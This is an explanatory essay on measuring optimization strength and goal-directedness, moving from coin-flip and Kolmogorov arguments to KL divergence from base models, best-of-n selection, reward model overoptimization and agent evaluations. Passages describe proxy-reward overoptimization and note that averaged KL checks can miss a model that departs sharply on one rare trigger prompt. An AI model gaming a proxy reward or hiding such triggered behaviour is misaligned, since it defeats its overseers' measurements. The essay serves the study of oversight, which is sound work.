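Altair's *Draft* on detecting optimization answers this with an analogy. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, the same as for any other sequence of 20 tosses. Yet anyone who saw 20 heads would suspect the coin. If one coin in 1,000 always lands heads, then after 20 heads the odds are about 1,050 to 1 that this is one of those coins.

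Now suppose the tosses give a random-looking sequence. We can imagine a coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence, and this hypothesis fits the tosses as well as the all-heads hypothesis did before. But there are about a million possible sequences. If one coin in 1,000 is rigged, and each sequence has an equal share of the rigged coins, the prior probability of a coin rigged for this sequence is about one in a billion. This low prior exactly cancels the advantage of the perfect fit, so the odds are still 999 to 1 that the coin is fair.

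Altair treats goals in the same way. A goal made up to fit the final state explains it perfectly, but its prior is too low for it to beat chance. Only a goal with a short description can have a high enough prior. He also argues that real goals are likely to be short, because if an optimizer stores its ordering inside itself, the ordering has to be much smaller than a description of the whole system, of which the optimizer is only a part.

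### Kolmogorov complexity

Altair makes "short description" precise using Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low K, because a short loop prints them. A million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million. If each n-bit program has a prior of 2⁻ⁿ, a 100-bit program that prints a given sequence of 1,000 tosses has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and predicts the sequence with certainty. The fair coin gives the sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the odds favour the program by about 900 bits. This works even for patterns that nobody would see at a glance, such as the binary digits of π.

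No algorithm can calculate K for every x. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints x, we would have to know that no shorter program ever prints it, but some of those may run for ever without our being able to prove that they do. We can instead estimate K by limiting the programs' running time and memory. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the estimate falls towards K as these limits rise, so every estimate is an upper bound. Finding a short program therefore proves that there is a pattern and can reveal a goal, but failing to find one never rules out either.

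K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. A constant of 500 bits hardly matters for a million tosses but overwhelms any evidence from 20 tosses. One of Altair's readers asked whether "non-random" meant compressible by some specific compressor. Altair answered that he had K in mind, which leaves only the choice of language open, but that choice can decide the result for short observations.

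A more basic problem is that a pattern need not come from optimization. A coin with two heads also lands heads 20 times in a row, without optimizing for anything.

### Why optima tend to be simple

Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, give an argument that supports part of Altair's approach. Take a finite set of candidates X and a function f that scores them. A program can list the candidates, sort them by score and print the one with rank r. So for problems of a given size n,

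K(candidate with rank r | n) ≤ K(X | n) + K(f | n) + K(r | n) + a constant

The vertical bar means that the program receives n as input. If the set and the scoring function are simple, the best candidate must be simple too, because its rank is 1. For example, if the task is to maximize the number of ones in an n-bit string, the best string is all ones. The worst candidate is also simple, and in this example it is all zeros.

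The converse doesn't hold, because a simple final state may be mediocre or even the worst under a simple goal. Different simple goals also share an optimum much more often than randomly chosen goals would, because there are so few simple states. For example, the string of all ones also has the longest run of ones and the largest value as a binary number. The final state alone is therefore often not enough to identify the goal that produced it.

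Complex goals can also have complex optima. Suppose a manager assigns 100 people to 100 jobs, using a table of how well each person suits each job. The best assignment typically looks random and takes about 525 bits to describe, but anyone who has the table can describe it briefly as the best assignment for that table. It is therefore more useful to measure the complexity of the goal, given what we know of the environment, than the complexity of the final state.

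### Predicting actions from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. They assume that a system with utility function u would act as a soft maximizer, which takes better actions more often but not always. For a single decision, its probability of taking action a is

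P_β(a) = exp(β·u(a)) ÷ Σ exp(β·u(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and u(a) is the expected utility of a given what the system observes. The number β represents competence. When β is 0 the choice is random, when it is very large the system nearly always takes the best action, and when it is negative the system prefers bad actions. Among all policies with the same expected utility, the soft maximizer is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the system except the goal and how well it does.

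The score is how much better the best-fitting soft maximizer predicts the system's actions than uniform guessing does:

score = the largest value, over all β, of the average of log₂[P_β(action) ÷ (1/number of actions)]

The average is over the actions the system really takes. If it makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Uniform guessing gives each direction a probability of 50%. The table compares soft maximizers with different levels of competence.

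| Predicted chance of going towards the cheese | Average gain over guessing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.21 bits |
| 99% | −0.34 bits |

The best prediction is 80%, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away from it, because a soft maximizer with negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese, but would score 1 bit for the goal of being on the left.

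### When the goal is unknown

If nobody knows the goal, one can calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. Suppose the tray has 16 buttons, each of which puts the marble in a different slot, and a machine presses the buttons for slots 13 to 16 equally often.

| Supposed utility function | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 for slots 13 to 16, 0 for the rest | 2 bits |
| The slot number | 1.57 bits |
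| Minus the slot number | 1.57 bits |
| 1 for odd slots, 0 for even slots | 0 bits |

If the class contains only these four functions, the first one is the inferred goal and the machine scores 2 bits, without anyone having to say which slots were good. But if the class contains every function of the slot, some soft maximizer can match any pattern of presses as closely as we like. The score is then the KL divergence of the presses from uniform guessing, which is also 2 bits here, but the inferred goal no longer adds anything to the calculation.

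MacDermott and colleagues recognise that if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since its goal could be to act exactly as it does. They avoid this by choosing which variables the goal may depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative. However, a system that pursues something the chosen variables leave out will score too low.

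They prove four useful properties:

- Multiplying the utilities by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is never negative and can't exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions. Random behaviour scores zero, while a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy reaches the maximum.
- A system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect.
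- If a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high, allowing for any utility function over each. This means we needn't look far into the future to find evidence of a goal.

Because the first property covers multiplication by −1, the score treats helping and hindering alike. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. The unsigned score seems fine for measuring how strongly something steers, but it can't show in which direction.

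The calculation for a known goal starts with a guess for β. It works backwards from the last decision to find what a soft maximizer would do at each step, then compares that policy's expected utility with the system's. It raises β if the system does better, lowers it if the system does worse, and repeats until the two utilities match. This always approaches the best β. When the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the same process adjusts it along with β. The network may settle on a function that isn't the best available, so the result is only a lower limit. Both versions require running other policies in the environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour isn't enough.

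### Tests in a gridworld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them. A wind sometimes blows it one square further up than intended. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to regions extending two, three or four squares along the edges, and measured the best policy for each. The scores are in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

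| Length of goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for an inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of optimization, and the values in the first column mostly fall as the goal grows. The second column stays high because the best policy heads for the nearest part of the goal region, and a utility function that rewards only the squares there predicts its moves better than the true reward does. The method therefore attributes a narrower goal to the policy than the one that produced it, which is a mild form of choosing the preference ordering after the fact.

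The first row shows the other weakness. The inferred score is lower than the true reward's score, presumably because the search didn't find the best function. The neural network should be able to represent something close to the true reward, and the highest score over a class can't be lower than the score of any function in it.

In the other experiment, policies took random actions some of the time. At the lowest level of randomness, 10%, the score was only 2.4 nats for the true reward but 26.1 for an inferred goal. A likely reason is that a soft maximizer is less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward, whereas these policies were just as likely to move randomly at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. The score therefore depends on whether a system makes the kind of mistakes a soft maximizer would make, as well as on how many it makes. With more randomness, both scores fell close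 to zero.

Small differences in behaviour can also lead to very different scores, because two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object more generally that every policy scores zero if there is no cheese in the corridor, or if a black hole pulls the mouse to the same place whichever way it goes. Even a mouse desperately searching for cheese would score zero. This seems a fair objection to a measure of how much the mouse wants cheese, but a measure of how much it steers the outcome should be zero here, because nothing the mouse does affects the result.

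Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin or to win quickly, and the same strokes may fit all three. They also add a second mouse, so each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The computation needed to work this out grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That is true of maximum entropy goal-directedness, although two people who agree on the model, the variables and the class of goals can still check each other's score.

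### Agents and devices

Uniform guessing is a weak competitor. A falling stone moves very predictably, so the goal of reaching the ground beats guessing easily, but the laws of motion predict its path better still. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare goals with mechanical explanations. A device responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, possibly with some noise. An agent takes the best action for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis is a weighted average over many possible rules or goals, and Bayes' rule gives

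probability of an agent = P(actions | agent) ÷ [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

if both were equally likely beforehand.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices chose each move based on the previous move and the kind of square ahead. The table shows how surprising each path was under the two hypotheses, measured as minus the natural logarithm of its probability. The lower number in each row marks the better explanation.

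| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

In another test, the triangle set off for one balloon and then changed course for another. Treating the triangle as an agent with a fixed goal explained this path worse than treating it as a device (92.1 compared with 64.5, where lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change goals occasionally, its figure dropped to 30.3.

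The comparison measures how sure we can be that a system has a goal, not how strongly it optimizes. The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary gives stronger evidence of being an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon, partly because it made many more moves for us to observe.

A system can also be an agent in this sense without planning. The network that suggested moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without looking ahead. A full description of its mechanism is a huge list of numbers, but the short description "it wants to win at Go" predicts a lot of its behaviour. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe.

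Orseau and colleagues considered extending the device hypothesis to all programs, with shorter ones more likely. But one of those programs can contain a general planner, so describing any agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner to the description. With enough data, the distinction between agents and devices could nearly vanish. They suggest making slow programs less likely as well. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything may then start to look like an agent. To counter this, they propose making complex goals less likely by doubling the penalty for their length. The doubling looks arbitrary, and whether a system is classified as an agent may depend on it.

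### Kosoy's charge for the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches AI alignment, proposed a measure that puts the price of the goal into the formula. Let C be a cost in bits that covers the length of a program and the time and memory it uses. For a policy π, a utility function U and beliefs ζ about the environment,

g = lowest C(π′) among policies π′ that do at least as well as π − C(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ)

The policy's goal-directed intelligence is the highest value of g over all choices of U and ζ. The last term penalizes beliefs that depart from a standard prior ζ₀. Without it, one could explain any behaviour by supposing the system believes that any other behaviour leads to disaster.

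Suppose the shortest description of any policy that does as well as π is 1,000 bits long, and that describing π's goal takes 200 bits and its beliefs 50. The score is then 750 bits. Now suppose the goal is instead taken to be doing exactly what π does. Stating that goal requires describing π, so it takes about as many bits as the policy, and the score is about zero or below. Kosoy gave essentially this reply to a reader who objected that any policy maximizes such a made-up goal with very little extra code. It is a good answer to the original paradox.

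Computing time matters because a short program can find the best policy for U, given ζ, if we ignore how long it takes to run. Measured by program length alone, no policy would then be much more complex than its goal and beliefs. If the measure also counts running time, a policy can be much more complex than they are, as in a puzzle whose solution is easy to check but hard to find. The measure adds the logarithm of the running time, so searching through all n-bit answers adds about as much complexity as storing the right one. Kosoy later realised that a version that ignores computing time can also work, since the standard prior is itself uncomputable, but a perfect score then requires an uncomputable policy.

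For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, this is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes, with a default probability of 2^(−C) for each policy. The default therefore depends on how heavily C weights time and memory. Nobody has an efficient way to find the policy with the lowest C in general, so the measure is mainly useful as a definition.

All three approaches replace the preference ordering with a class of goals and a prior over them. MacDermott and colleagues treat all the goals in their class equally and exclude the rest. Orseau and colleagues gave each of the four balloons the same weight. Kosoy allows any goal that a program can compute, but gives less weight to more complex ones. The choice of class and prior can change the result. If "stay close to a wall" had been among the triangle's possible goals, the path along the walls might have looked much more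 like an agent's.

### One behaviour, many goals

A class of goals and a prior are still not enough to infer a goal from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

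Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Take a beginner at chess who keeps losing her queen. The natural explanation is that she wants to win but plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three others that fit equally well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
- She wants to make exactly these moves, and plans perfectly.
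- She wants to avoid exactly these moves, and her planner always picks the worst option.

A preference for simplicity favours such explanations instead of excluding them. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to work out the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three strange explanations adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so all of them are close to the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would not help.

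The natural explanation also has a reversed version, in which the beginner wants to lose and her planner treats every reward function as its opposite. This reversed pair is about as simple as the original because it only adds two minus signs. A machine that acted on the reversed goal would try to make her lose.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. One could design a language in which the natural explanation is just the symbol 0, making it the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the natural explanation is more complex than the strange ones, because it would have to specify each human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate or wine. Judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even for the same person on different occasions.

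This result is a problem for measuring optimization strength, because the same moves show no optimization under the first strange explanation and perfect optimization under the second. Maximum entropy goal-directedness avoids the problem by allowing only one kind of planner, the soft maximizer, and by limiting what the goal can depend on. The reversed goal still fits, but it gives the same score. Kosoy's measure excludes all four alternatives. A goal of making exactly these moves is too complex, and a system that does badly at its supposed goal can't get a high score, because a very simple policy would do at least as well.

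Kosoy conjectured that if a policy scores highly enough under two different goals, acting on one of them will also satisfy the other. A reader replied that this would still not identify the goal. Kosoy answered that it didn't need to, since the purpose was to help achieve the goal. She also came to think that her formal statement of the conjecture was false, though a modified version might hold.

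Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring goals takes assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be learned from behaviour, and that people must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. They do not claim that inferring goals is impossible, so these replies do not refute them. One such assumption is that the system is trying to do well, within its limits. This seems reasonable for a chess program, whose designers built it to win. It is much less safe for a person with systematic biases, or for a system whose mistakes nobody understands, because the measure may then count a bias as a goal.

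## Applying the measures to trained AI systems

For most optimizers, finding the default distribution means running trials or guessing. It is easier for language models, which calculate a probability for every possible token (a word or part of a word) before choosing one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the chance that the model would write exactly that text, so researchers can compare two models' output distributions directly. AI developers routinely do this with KL divergence.

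The default is the base model π₀, the model before the fine-tuning or selection whose strength we want to measure. If π is the tuned model, x a prompt and y a response, then

KL from the base model = the average of log₂[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)]

where the prompts come from some chosen set and the tuned model writes the responses.

### Estimating KL from sampled text

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, far too many to sum over when computing the KL divergence. The usual method is to sample some responses from the tuned model, compute each one's probability under both models, and average the log ratios. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) explains that this estimate is right on average but very noisy, and can even be negative, although the KL divergence never is.

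Suppose at some point in a reply, the tuned model writes "yes" with probability 90% and "no" with probability 10%, while the base model gives each 50%. The true divergence for that token is 0.53 bits. A sampled "yes" contributes 0.85 bits and a sampled "no" contributes −2.32, so averaging over a small sample with too many "no"s gives a negative estimate. The paper's estimator uses the sampled text only to choose contexts. For each token, it calculates the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is 0.53 bits here whichever word the model writes.

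PyTorch's function *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* instead adds a correction so that no token contributes a negative amount. In the example, "yes" contributes 0.21 bits and "no" contributes 3.45, which again average 0.53. According to the function's documentation, the estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the model being measured. For text from any other source, the result is still positive and plausible, but it does not measure the KL.

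The calculation needs both models' token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for a commercial model. The result depends on the prompts and the length of the responses. If the models differ by 0.01 bits per token, a 50-token reply scores 0.5 bits and a 5,000-token reply scores 50 bits.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

Developers often fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. To stop the tuned model from drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty and maximize

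average reward − λ × KL from the base model

with KL in nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known solution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) ÷ Z

Here r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

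λ ln Z − λ D(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy does as well.

For example, suppose 20% of the base model's replies are polite, and polite replies earn a reward of 1 and others 0. With λ = 0.5, the best policy is polite 65% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.68 bits from the base model. Halving λ raises these figures to 93% and 1.83 bits. The relative odds of any two polite replies stay the same.

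This policy is the soft maximizer used to infer goals from behaviour, with the base model replacing the uniform distribution. Of all policies that earn the same average reward, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If a trained policy earns that reward with a larger divergence, the excess comes from changes that were not needed to earn it.

We can also use the formula to construct a reward from a tuned model. If we define the reward of each response y as λ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], any tuned model π is the exact optimum for that reward, even if its training went badly wrong. Similarly, any final state fits a goal made up afterwards. A high KL therefore doesn't show that a model is good at pursuing what its developers rewarded.

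### Choosing the best of n responses

A simpler way to optimize is to have the base model write n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. The model doesn't change, so the optimization score applies to the model and the selector together.

Let u be the share of the base model's responses that a given response beats. If there are no ties and repeated responses are very unlikely, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 by default. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the best response's rank is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 by default. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

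KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

We can compare this with the expected bits of improbability. The default probability of doing at least as well as a response at rank u is 1 − u, and the average of −log₂(1 − u) for the best of n is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ ln 2 bits

which comes to 4.88 bits for n = 16.

| Responses to choose from | KL from the base model | Expected bits of improbability | Chance of beating one base response |
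|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1.44 bits | 50% |
| 2 | 0.28 bits | 2.16 bits | 67% |
| 4 | 0.92 bits | 3.01 bits | 80% |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 4.88 bits | 94% |
| 1,000 | 8.52 bits | 10.80 bits | 99.9% |

A single response scores 1.44 bits of improbability with no selection, for the same reason that the untouched marble had a positive score. Subtracting this baseline leaves 3.43 bits for n = 16, which is still more than the KL divergence. The two figures differ because improbability measures how hard it is to do that well by chance, while the KL divergence measures how clearly the response's rank reveals the selection.

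Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit, even when no two different responses earn the same reward. Suppose the base model answers "0" or "1" with equal probability, and "1" earns more. Choosing the best of 16 answers almost always produces a "1", so the true KL is about 1 bit, but the formula gives 2.65. As n increases, the true KL never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact if n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, which is usually true for long texts but not for short answers. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that corrects the formula using the base model's probability of the chosen response.

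The same selection can therefore have two scores. If a model writes 16 long essays that each end in "yes" or "no", picking the best essay scores about 2.65 bits when we count the whole text. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely by default, the same choice scores at most 1 bit when we count only the verdict.

### Reward against KL

In the best-known experiment on this subject, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized GPT-3-style language models against a proxy and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL in nats, these formulas fit the results:

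- Best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, but it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is about 14 bits of KL. It peaks at d = α/2β. The same lower gold score can occur on both sides of the peak, and past the peak, more KL means a lower gold score.

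In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a model raise KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly and raise KL only slightly. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score. One could similarly describe a tuned model by the n at which best-of-n reaches the same proxy score. That seems a fairer comparison, but it uses the reward to rank the responses.

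*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Models with small KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length.

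Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved how much reward a given KL can buy. In their model, the rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any positive t, the gain in average reward from a KL of K nats is at most

K/t + tσ²/2

This limit is lowest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a KL of 1.84 nats from the base model, so the average reward can't rise by more than 1.92 standard deviations. It rises by 1.77, so best-of-n comes close to this limit. Reweighting the base model by exponentiated reward reaches the limit exactly. The extra KL that Gao and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning must therefore have come largely from changes that the proxy reward did not require.

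The reward model's training data sets a second limit. With M comparisons between responses, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Even if p were 1, 300,000 comparisons could support only 13.3 nats, or 19 bits, of useful KL. A larger KL can't raise the limit on the true reward, however much the proxy score improves.

Aouad and colleagues tested how useful optimization depends on the amount of data, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The experiment could hardly distinguish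 the first two, though the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The results support the idea that useful optimization grows very slowly with data, but the gold reward came from another model rather than from people.

### Changes the task did not require

When a response either succeeds or fails, the least KL from the base model needed to make success certain is −log₂ of the base model's success rate. This equals Yudkowsky's number with all successful responses tied for best. Sampling from the base model until a response succeeds achieves this minimum. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) use this fact in *RL's Razor* to explain why reinforcement learning damages a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy given answers.

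In one task, a model was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit with the same parity (even or odd). Suppose the model starts by naming all ten digits equally often. When shown a four, it can become perfectly accurate by naming the five even digits equally often, which is a KL divergence of 1 bit from its starting distribution. If it instead learns from a teacher that always answers "0", it becomes just as accurate, but the KL divergence is 3.32 bits, and the extra 2.32 bits don't improve its accuracy.

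Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, including success-or-failure rewards, a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. Intuitively, reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of responses the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can move the model towards answers it would rarely have given.

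They then trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured how much worse each became at unrelated tasks. KL on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In the digit task, it explained 96%, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained at most 58%. When supervised fine-tuning used answers designed to minimize KL, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned rather than on the training method.

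These figures use the divergence in the opposite direction, D(π₀‖π), which grows when a tuned model becomes less likely to give responses the base model gave. The direction used in the rest of this section explained 93% in the digit task. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why the relationship holds, or whether it holds in the largest models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. KL seems useful for warning of side effects, but not reliable for measuring their size.

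Bostock looked for unnecessary changes in a different way, using transformers (the type of network behind language models) with only 18,000 to 402,000 parameters. The transformers first learned to continue a sequence that alternated between numbers from 0 to 7 and numbers from 8 to 15. A fixed rule determined each number from the previous 16, apart from 2% random errors. In a second stage, the transformer and the rule took turns supplying numbers. Bostock rewarded some transformers when the rule's next number was 0, 2, 4 or 6, and others when it was 0 or 4, or any of six numbers.

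To measure optimization, Bostock compared the entropy of the next number in two conditions. In one, the transformer responded to each sequence. In the other, Bostock put the same response after many different sequences, then averaged the entropy over many such responses. If a share p of the eight possible numbers counts as success and the model succeeds with probability s, a model that treats all successes alike and all failures alike should lower the entropy by

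s log₂(s/p) + (1 − s) log₂[(1 − s)/(1 − p)]

provided all eight numbers are equally likely in the fixed condition. This is also the least KL that can raise the success rate from p to s. Take a model that aims for six of the eight numbers and succeeds 85% of the time. The formula gives 0.04 bits. But if the model gets its successes by always producing a 2, and always fails with a 3, the entropy falls by 2.39 bits. The gap shows that the model has narrowed the outcomes far more than its reward required.

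Most of the trained models scored close to the formula for their own task. A model trained to aim for 0 and 4 could do well on the four-number task, sometimes better than models of the same size trained for that task. However, the fall in entropy was too large for its success rate, so Bostock could tell which task a model had trained on. The result is encouraging, but it covers only tiny models with eight possible outcomes and a short list of candidate goals.

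Bostock also measured impact, the KL divergence between the outcomes in the two conditions. Impact grew with model size but separated the tasks less well. The fixed responses succeeded quite often because training had biased the models towards numbers that tend to work. Holding responses fixed leaves this bias in the default, so the score excludes its contribution to the model's success. Comparing the model with an untrained one or with random outputs would include the bias, but would also change what the score means. When Bostock had the models predict the outcomes themselves, those with narrower targets tended to underestimate their own optimization.

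### Style, imitation and skill

KL from the base model counts every change in wording, whether or not it matters. Suppose a tuned model opens each reply with a phrase that the base model used once in a thousand replies. That habit adds 10 bits. If the base model switched randomly between British and American spelling, and the tuned model uses British spelling for all 50 affected words in an essay, that adds another 50 bits. But if the base model agreed to a dangerous request 1% of the time and the tuned model always agrees, that adds only 6.6 bits.

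The opposite failure, missing optimization that the base model already does, is more serious for judging how strongly a system steers. A base model trained on the games of chess masters may already play to win, because imitating their moves means choosing moves that win. Its KL divergence from itself is still zero. Gao and colleagues measured KL from models that had already learned to imitate human demonstrations of following instructions, so their figures exclude any optimization learned in that training.

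A prompt can also give a model a goal without fine-tuning. The base model normally gets the same prompt, so a model that follows the instruction "win this game" can win and still score zero. One can instead compare the same model with and without the instruction, using its behaviour without the instruction as the default. This default is easy to sample, and the comparison measures how much the instruction changes behaviour. But a model that would have tried to win anyway still scores zero.

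### When KL on text limits effects on the world

KL divergence cannot grow along a causal chain, so the KL divergence between two models' text also limits the divergence between the text's effects, provided the world responds to the same text in the same way whichever model wrote it. For an agent that reads replies and acts again, we add up the divergence over all of its messages, including any hidden reasoning that affects later messages. Replies from users and websites add nothing to this total if they depend only on the exchange so far.

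This limits how common a rare event can become, but even a small KL allows a large increase. If the base model would cause some accident once in a million exchanges, and the tuned model's KL over a whole exchange is 2 bits, the tuned model can cause the accident in up to 13% of exchanges. A KL of 0.1 bits still allows almost 0.9%, which is thousands of times the original rate. Making the accident certain would take about 20 bits, so both of these KL values rule that out.

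Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further. If a model departs from the base model on only one prompt in 1,000, but by 20 bits on that prompt, its average KL is 0.02 bits. A person who knows the prompt could then trigger the accident every time. Checking the largest KL across tested prompts would help, but it would miss prompts that nobody thought to test.

The limit also fails if the world treats the two models differently for reasons other than the text they produce. If a company gives the tuned model access to email but would never have given it to the base model, the text alone no longer accounts for the difference in effects. To apply the theorem, we have to imagine the base model with the same access and the same users. The base model's default behaviour might then be little more than invalid commands.

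### Goal-directedness in language model agents

An agent built on a language model can run commands or operate tools, so its results depend on more than its text. A low score may mean that it can't do a task or that it isn't trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the ratio

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (best return its abilities allow − random return)

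The tasks used simulated blocks with heights between 5 and 10 centimetres. In one task, an agent could measure the blocks as often as it liked, with errors of about 10%, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. With three blocks to choose from, the average height is 15 centimetres for a random tower and 16.25 for the best one. If an agent measures well enough to average 16.2 but actually averages 16, its goal-directedness is its actual gain over a random tower divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.0/1.2, or 83%.

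Everitt and colleagues tested the steps separately to find how well each agent's abilities would let it perform. In the tower task, they asked the agent to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent building 10,000 towers, making errors of that size but always choosing the two blocks it believed were tallest. Other tasks required splitting the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes a fifth of the agent's actions went wrong at random during these tasks, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it.

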